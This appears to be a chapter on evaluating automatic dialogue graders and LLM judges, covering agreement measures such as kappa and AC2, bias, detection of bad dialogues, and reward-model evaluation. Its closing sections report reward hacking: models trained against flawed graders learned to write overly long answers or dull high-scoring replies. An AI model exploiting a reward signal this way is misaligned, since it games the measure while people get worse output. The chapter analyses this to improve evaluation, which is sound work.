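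Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, examined how this affects decisions. A common rule in essay scoring is to accept a program only if its quadratic kappa with human scores is at least 0.70. They trained grading programs on school essays that each had two human scores, using either the average or the sum of the two as the label. The results for one essay topic were as follows.

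| Label | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two scores | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.675 |
| Sum of two scores | 0.324 | 0.543 | 0.702 |

The grader fails the rule with one label and passes with the other, although the raters' scores are the same. Doewes and colleagues attribute this to the longer scale, but doubling every score would not by itself change kappa, because it multiplies both the observed and the expected quadratic penalty by four. Kappa probably rises because the sum keeps half-points that rounding the average removes. Linear kappa changed least between the two labels on most topics, and Doewes and colleagues suggest using it instead, with a new threshold.

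They also rearranged a table of results on a scale from 0 to 3. The original grader had an accuracy of 66% and a quadratic kappa of 0.765. Moving correct answers from other scores to a score of 1 left accuracy at 66% but reduced kappa to 0.599. They then swapped the counts of correct answers on two scores, 1,000 and 5, and kappa rose to 0.855. Kappa tends to fall when correct answers pile up in the middle of the scale and rise when they pile up at an end, far from the remaining scores. The tables are invented, and each change alters the mix of essays in the test. They show that a grader can pass a fixed threshold such as 0.70 on one set of dialogues and fail it on another while making the same mistakes on both.

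In the most extreme example from Doewes and colleagues, two raters give a 9 to almost all of 1,000 essays, and their quadratic kappa is only 0.488. The paper reports exact agreement of 99.8%, but the raters' printed scores differ in four places, which makes it 99.6%. Only five essays received anything other than two 9s. That is too few to tell whether the raters are excellent or careless at recognising a weak essay, so neither the high agreement nor the low kappa is much evidence of their skill.

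### The proposed replacement

In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) varied dataset size, score balance and scale range, using real and synthetic essay scores. They found cases where quadratic kappa was unstable or misleading, and favour variants of AC2, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Yannakoudakis and Cummins had recommended the same family of measures in 2015.

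AC2 keeps the general form of kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but estimates chance differently:

chance agreement = T / (g(g − 1)) × Σ π_k (1 − π_k)

Here g is the number of levels and π_k is the share of score k, averaged over the human and grader scores. T is the sum of the agreement weights over all pairs of scores. With quadratic weights on five levels, two scores d points apart have an agreement weight of 1 − d²/16, and T is 18.75.

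When one score is very common, the sum is small, so AC2's estimate of chance agreement is low. AC2 therefore avoids the low values that kappa gives for lopsided data. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC2 as more stable when some scores are much more common than others. But a grader can also raise its AC2 by always giving the common score, as the three graders show.

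| Grader | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | AC2 | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.919 | 0.449 | 0.85 | 0 |
| B | 0.944 | 0.681 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.947 | 0.664 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

AC2 ranks the constant guess highest. Yannakoudakis and Cummins say in a footnote that a measure should penalise a system that always assigns the most common score, so this is a serious drawback by their own standard. Their second choice, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, assumes that chance spreads scores evenly over the levels. It gives 0.68, 0.78 and 0.79, which ranks A last but still gives it a fairly high score. AC2 may suit agreement between two careful human raters, neither of whom would give every dialogue a 4. It should not replace kappa for a trained grader, which may well learn to give nearly every dialogue a 4.

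### A prompted judge of Farsi dialogue

The measures also diverge on real dialogues. In *TalkFa*, Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) had people rate 7,200 Farsi dialogues written by six language models, each before and after fine-tuning. Ratings ran from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 5 (highly natural and coherent). GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, then rated the same dialogues. The table compares its ratings with the human ratings for each model's dialogues.

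| Dialogues written by | Average human score, before and after fine-tuning | Within one | Linear kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.04, 1.70 | 92.4% | 0.387 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.06, 1.81 | 84.8% | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.12, 2.03 | 84.2% | 0.309 | 0.412 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.28, 2.74 | 75.4% | 0.307 | 0.486 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.61, 1.91 | 73.5% | 0.188 | 0.381 |
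| Mistral-Nemo | 1.03, 2.15 | 68.0% | 0.193 | 0.334 |
| Average | | 79.7% | 0.283 | 0.428 |

The judge came within one point of the human rating on 84.8% of the dialogues by Llama 3.2-1B and 75.4% of those by Mistral-Small. Linear kappa was almost the same for both, but the judge ranked Mistral-Small's dialogues more accurately. Based on the average human ratings, this is probably because Llama 3.2-1B wrote mostly bad dialogues, so a judge that gave low scores would seldom be far off. Mistral-Small's dialogues varied more in quality, which probably made large errors more likely but also made the dialogues easier to rank.

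The judge's overall within-one accuracy of 79.7% is little or no better than always answering 2. If the versions before and after fine-tuning supplied equal numbers of dialogues, the average human score was 1.62, so at most 21% of dialogues can have received a 4 or a 5. Always answering 2 would then have been within one point at least 79% of the time. For Mistral-Nemo, the figure would have been at least 80%, compared with the judge's 68%. The rank correlations show that the judge's scores carried some information about quality, but they were on average 0.45 points higher than the human scores, which reduced agreement.

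People were far more consistent than the judge. When an annotator rated 1,200 of the dialogues again, 85% of the scores matched, with a kappa of 0.76. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with people as moderate, a label that fits the rank correlation of 0.43 better than the linear kappa of 0.28.

### Scores that crowd towards the middle

A grader can also do well on most summary measures while avoiding the lowest and highest scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this in a medical test where the patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

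GPT-5, working from written instructions, came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings. ViT-Ordinal, an image model trained on scored drawings, did so on 91%. Their average errors differed more, at 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for ViT-Ordinal. Exact accuracies, estimated from these averages and the published squared errors, were roughly 43% and 58%, a gap of about 15 percentage points that within-one accuracy does not show.

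Many of GPT-5's errors were at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that people gave a 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 that people gave a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and 22 a 5. Within-one accuracy counts these one-point misses as correct. Mean bias may not reveal them either, since scores that are too high at the bottom offset scores that are too low at the top. Rank correlation also falls little if the order stays mostly right.

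The grader's average score at each human score is a better check. For grader B in the earlier example, these averages are 1.6, 2.5, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.3, so B's scores also crowd towards the middle, despite a mean bias near zero. Some crowding is unavoidable, because a mistake on a dialogue that deserves a 1 can only be too high, so the useful comparison is with another grader on the same data. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of all scores from GPT-5 and 25.6% of all scores from the trained model.

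Zhang and colleagues tried adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, and separately tried removing the medical wording in case it was making the model cautious.

| GPT-5's prompt | Within one | Average error | Exact on human 0s | Exact on human 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 examples | 94% | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical wording | 87% | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

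The examples more than doubled exact accuracy on the best drawings but raised within-one accuracy by only two points. Removing the medical wording made most results worse, so caution about medical judgments probably isn't the cause.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognise an extreme drawing but tends to avoid extreme scores. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4. However, it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5. A judge that merely tended to avoid the top score would still use it more often for the drawings that deserved it. GPT-5 seems instead not to have separated 4s from 5s the way the clinicians did, which would also explain why examples helped most at the top of the scale.

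## Choosing the measure by what the grader is for

Developers mostly use graders to compare chatbots, find bad dialogues or train another model. Different errors matter most for each use, so a grader that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

| Use | Errors that do the damage | Measure to report | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbots | Scores that favour one chatbot | Average error for each chatbot | Whether the difference between chatbots is larger than the bias |
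| Finding bad dialogues | Bad dialogues with passing scores | Share of bad dialogues found, and share of flagged dialogues that are bad | Results at several pass marks |
| Training another model | Wrong order among replies to the same prompt | Share of pairs in the right order | Human ratings of the highest-scoring replies |

### Comparing chatbots

Averaging a grader's scores over many dialogues cancels out most random error but does not reduce a bias for or against one chatbot.

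Suppose people rate 100 dialogues from each of two chatbots, P and Q, and P averages 3.6 while Q averages 3.4. Two graders score the same dialogues, and neither is ever off by more than one point. The first, a noisy grader, is wrong on 40 of each chatbot's dialogues, too high as often as too low. The second, a biased grader, is right on all of P's dialogues but scores 30 of Q's one point too high, perhaps because Q writes longer replies.

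| Scores from | P's average | Q's average | Exact | Within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Noisy grader | about 3.6 | about 3.4 | 60% | 100% |
| Biased grader | 3.6 | 3.7 | 85% | 100% |

The noisy grader's errors have a variance of 0.4 per dialogue, so the difference between its two averages is typically off by √(0.4/100 + 0.4/100) = 0.09 points. The true difference is 0.2, so this grader puts the chatbots in the right order about 99% of the time. The biased grader gets the order wrong, even though its exact accuracy is much higher.

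Developers can correct such a bias if they know its size. Human ratings of 100 dialogues from Q would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.09 points, and developers could then subtract it from Q's average over thousands of dialogues. A new chatbot needs its own estimate, because the grader's bias may vary with a chatbot's style.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, provide evidence that random errors average out. They used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, agreed with the visitors on only 65.7% of pairs, but its ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on almost as many pairs, 65.3%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.85, probably because its errors favoured particular chatbots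 more. With a different prompt, Claude also reached 0.97.

Bias changed the ranking of real models in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained copies of a three-billion-parameter model to write long answers, using a different automatic score as the reward for each copy. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 of the prompts, without knowing which model had written them.

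| Reward used in training | Words per answer | GPT-4's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L, word overlap | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore, similarity of meaning | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT, a small trained grader | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 ranked the model trained with GRM-Llama-3B first, but people ranked it last because its answers were far too long. People ranked the PrefBERT model first. Its overall human average of 3.36 must be a mistake, since its averages on the three sets of prompts run from 3.5 to 3.6, but correcting it would not change the ranking.

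### Finding bad dialogues

A company that wants to catch bad dialogues needs a pass mark, and staff review whatever scores below it. Suppose people would give 40 of 1,000 dialogues a 1 or a 2, and the grader scores them as follows.

| Grader's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad dialogues | 6 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
| Acceptable dialogues | 4 | 20 | 136 | 500 | 300 | 960 |

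The company could set the pass mark at 3 or at 4, or review nothing.

| Pass mark | Dialogues to review | Bad ones found | Share of reviewed dialogues that are bad | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | – | 96.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 192 | 80% | 17% | 83.2% |

Recall is the share of bad dialogues that the grader flags, and precision is the share of flagged dialogues that are bad. As in the earlier example of staff reviews, overall accuracy is highest if nobody reviews anything. Raising the pass mark from 3 to 4 adds 152 reviews and finds 16 more bad dialogues, or one for every 9.5 reviews. The change is worthwhile if missing a bad dialogue costs the company more than 9.5 reviews do.

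A grader that outputs probabilities allows a finer rule. If missing a bad dialogue is k times as bad as having to review one, staff should review any dialogue whose chance of being bad exceeds 1/k. In the earlier example of ordered cut-points, the most likely score was 3, but scores of 1 and 2 had a combined probability of 18%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 10%, so staff should read that dialogue.

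The company also has to check some dialogues that passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones measures precision but not recall. With a pass mark of 4, only 8 of the 808 passing dialogues are bad. A random sample of 100 would contain about one of them, so a reliable estimate of recall takes a much larger sample.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, report a case where higher accuracy came with worse detection of bad conversations. Their grader judges spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. It writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, such as whether the assistant cut the user off. It then gives a 1 if content and timing are both acceptable and a 0 otherwise.

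The researchers started with an audio model with seven billion parameters. They trained it to recognise events such as interruptions, then to imitate analyses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, giving half the reward for following the output format and half for the correct score. The data consisted of 6,361 synthetic dialogues, about 40% of them with deliberate errors, and 389 real recordings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

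| Test recordings | Number | Dual-axis grader | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, same sources as training | 273 | 98.5 | 56.0 | 74.7 |
| Synthetic, new sources | 233 | 96.1 | 57.1 | 67.8 |
| People talking to machines | 44 | 77.3 | 68.2 | 61.4 |
| People talking to people | 53 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 66.0 |

GPT-4o has the highest accuracy on conversations between people, nearly all of which went smoothly. Chen and colleagues also report macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives good and bad recordings equal weight. Their grader leads on this measure, 0.69 to 0.65.

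Together, the two sets of figures imply that only three to five of the 53 recordings were bad. The dual-axis grader found three of them and raised five to seven false alarms, while GPT-4o found one and raised at most two. Calling every recording good would have been right 91% to 94% of the time. The dual-axis grader looks more useful for finding bad conversations, although a difference of two recordings is weak evidence.

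### Good order, wrong scores

A fixed pass mark also fails if a judge ranks items reasonably well but scores the bad ones too high. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in three vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models judged 5,717 answers to questions about images, and one person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The last row of the table follows from the published number of answers at each human score.

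| Judge | Exact | Within one | Rank correlation | Average score for answers that people gave a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 32.2% | 75.1% | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4 15B | 34.2% | 76.1% | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Always 4 | 31.3% | 76.4% | undefined | 4.0 |

The constant guess has the highest within-one accuracy and Gemini has the lowest. But Gemini ranks the answers best, and it is the only judge whose average score for the worst answers is below 2, so it is the best choice for a developer looking for bad answers. The developer could also review, say, the lowest-scoring 5% instead of everything below a fixed mark. This would avoid the problem of scores that are too high overall, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

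Kumar and colleagues also calculated a range around each score that should contain the human score 90% of the time. They set the width from the judges' errors on half of the rated answers and tested the ranges on the other half. The ranges averaged about three points out of a possible four, so they ruled out very little.

The researchers argue that ranking and scoring are separate abilities. For LLaVA-Critic, questions about charts had the highest correlation of the 14 tasks, 0.51, but a wide range of 3.1 points. Questions based on Wikipedia images had a correlation of only 0.16 and a narrower range of 2.4. Differences in the human scores could explain part of this. If people give most answers to a task similar scores, even a poor judge will have narrow ranges and a low correlation. Saying that a judge "can rank" also overstates correlations between 0.29 and 0.45.

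Judges of this kind can score accurately on other data. On image captions, where each label combined several people's ratings, LLaVA-Critic matched the label exactly 80.9% of the time and came within one point 95.4% of the time. Kumar and colleagues credit the clearer task and the cleaner labels, but both changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Training another model on the scores

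When developers use a grader as a reward model, training usually compares several replies to the same prompt. Suppose people give two replies to one prompt a 2 and a 3, and two replies to another prompt a 4 and a 5. The grader gives the four replies 3, 2, 5 and 4. Its within-one accuracy is 100%, its mean bias is zero and its rank correlation over the four replies is 0.6. But it scores the worse reply higher for both prompts, so a model trained on its scores would learn to write the worse replies. A grader that scored every reply one point too high would do no harm here, because it would keep the replies to each prompt in the right order.

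The measure to report is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the grader correctly orders two replies to the same prompt. Rank correlation over a whole test set can be high merely because the grader has learned which prompts tend to get good replies.

Tied scores are also a problem. The reinforcement learning method behind WavReward standardises the scores for each prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every reply gets the same score. The dual-axis grader gives only 0 or 1. If a model writes four replies and each has an 80% chance of being acceptable, all four get the same score 41% of the time.

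Chen and colleagues chose two levels because people agree more often on a yes-or-no judgment, and because users tend to dislike a conversation that fails badly on either content or timing. They acknowledge that a two-level reward may carry too little information for some kinds of training. They also lacked the resources to test their grader in reinforcement learning, so its value as a reward is still unknown.

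Fractional scores avoid most ties, but with two replies per prompt, standardising turns scores of 3.9 and 4.0 into the same training signal as scores of 1 and 5. The model would then learn a strong preference from a difference that may mean nothing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with requests that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

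### Which measures predict the result of training

Frick and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model predict the quality of a model trained on its scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring reply to each prompt with another of the 16 and trained a copy of Llama to prefer the top-scoring one. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies with one another and with untrained models.

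Five of the nine reward models raised Llama's rating above its original 1178, the best of them to 1216. The other four left it slightly lower, at 1172 to 1176, which is within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best. The rank correlation over 20 chatbots, which suits comparing chatbots, had almost no relation to them. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because DPO learns from individual pairs, while a ranking of chatbots averages over thousands. Each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt gave the best prediction, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

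Later tests suggest that the right measure depends on how developers use the scores. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies from a language model. The reward models' accuracy on the team's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose.

They also used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where the model being trained keeps writing new replies. Accuracy identified the weakest reward models, but those that scored between 50% and 69% gave similarly good results. Some reward models with high scores did poorly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained, or were trained on different kinds of prompts. High accuracy is therefore necessary for this use but not enough.

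*R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the models trained with them, while a stricter score that also requires sound reasons correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, so the weak correlation is partly to be expected. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its tests predict results better than other benchmarks do, both for PPO and for picking the best of several replies.

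### Errors that training finds

When a grader is used as a reward model, training makes its rare errors more common. Suppose one reply in 100 has a feature that earns it a 5 from the grader, although people would give it a 2. This lowers the grader's accuracy on a random test set by one percentage point. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 replies, there is a 15% chance that at least one of them has the feature, and with 100 replies the chance is 63%. A model trained on these scores will learn to produce the feature more often.

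This happened with GRM-Llama-3B, which gave higher scores to longer answers. After 60 training steps, the model trained with it was already writing answers of the maximum permitted length. PrefBERT was a better grader to train with, although it has only 150 million parameters, a twentieth as many as GRM-Llama-3B. People gave a 4 or a 5 to 51% of the answers from the model trained with PrefBERT, compared with 38% before training and 32% for the model trained with GRM-Llama-3B.

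PrefBERT reads a reference answer and a new answer, but not the prompt, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it with squared error on 19,000 examples, after converting the 1–5 ratings to that range. Only some of the labels are human ratings, although Li and colleagues describe them as such. One source, *MOCHA* (2020), contains human scores for how closely an answer matches the correct one. The other, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), builds on a dataset from *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023). For that dataset, GPT-4 wrote answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, so the labels reflect GPT-4's idea of a good answer. PrefBERT's advantage over GRM-Llama-3B may also come from the reference answer, which GRM-Llama-3B does not use.

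Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, trained graders on 1,600 Japanese dialogues of 32 turns. People had rated 12 impressions of the chatbot from 0 to 10, including empathy, trust and how easy it was to keep the conversation going. The researchers added a regression head to each of two language models and trained them with squared error. On the test dialogues, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43 for the 1.8-billion-parameter grader and 0.81 for the 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-3.5, prompted as a judge, reached 0.29.

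The larger grader's results are surprisingly good. Its correlation for trust was 0.89, which by Uto's formula for the human ceiling requires ratings with a reliability of at least 0.79. Few ratings of a personal impression are that consistent. Yoshida and colleagues say only that they split the data 8:1:1, so parts of the same dialogue may be in both the training and test sets.

They then used the larger grader as a reward for two chatbots with seven billion parameters each. For every impression, they trained one version of each chatbot with DPO and another with PPO. One person ranked replies from the original chatbot and its two trained versions, with 100 examples per impression. The table shows some results for one chatbot, called calm, after DPO. A rank of 1 is best and 3 is worst.

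| Impression | 1.8B grader's correlation | 7B grader's correlation | Change in 7B grader's score | Human rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (speaks from its own perspective) | 0.44 | 0.79 | +0.76 | 1.76, 1.84 |
| Ease of conversation | 0.36 | 0.79 | +0.53 | 1.74, 2.01 |
| Empathy | 0.46 | 0.85 | +0.40 | 2.19, 1.44 |
| Personality | 0.40 | 0.76 | +0.59 | 2.14, 1.36 |
| Trust | 0.55 | 0.89 | +0.47 | 2.10, 1.56 |

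Training with DPO improved the human rank on ten of the 12 impressions, so the grader was useful as a reward. But its scores poorly measured how much the chatbot had improved on each impression. They rose most for agency, where the human rank became slightly worse, and least for empathy, where the human rank improved greatly. Across all 12 impressions, the rise in the grader's score correlated with the improvement in human rank at about −0.2. A single person did the ranking, so small differences may be due to chance.

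PPO hardly changed the grader's scores. Yoshida and colleagues found that the grader gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", as long as the replies sounded natural. They suspect that PPO taught the chatbots to write more of these replies.

Developers can look for such weaknesses before they train the chatbot. They can have it write 4, 16 and 64 replies to each of 50 prompts, then ask people to compare the reply the grader scores highest with a randomly chosen one. If the top-scoring reply wins less often as the number of replies grows, the grader's errors are starting to outweigh what it has learned. Frick and colleagues ran a similar test on programming problems with automatically checked answers and found that many reward models picked worse answers when they had more to choose from. People should also rate samples during training, because the chatbot may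 start to write replies unlike any in the original test.
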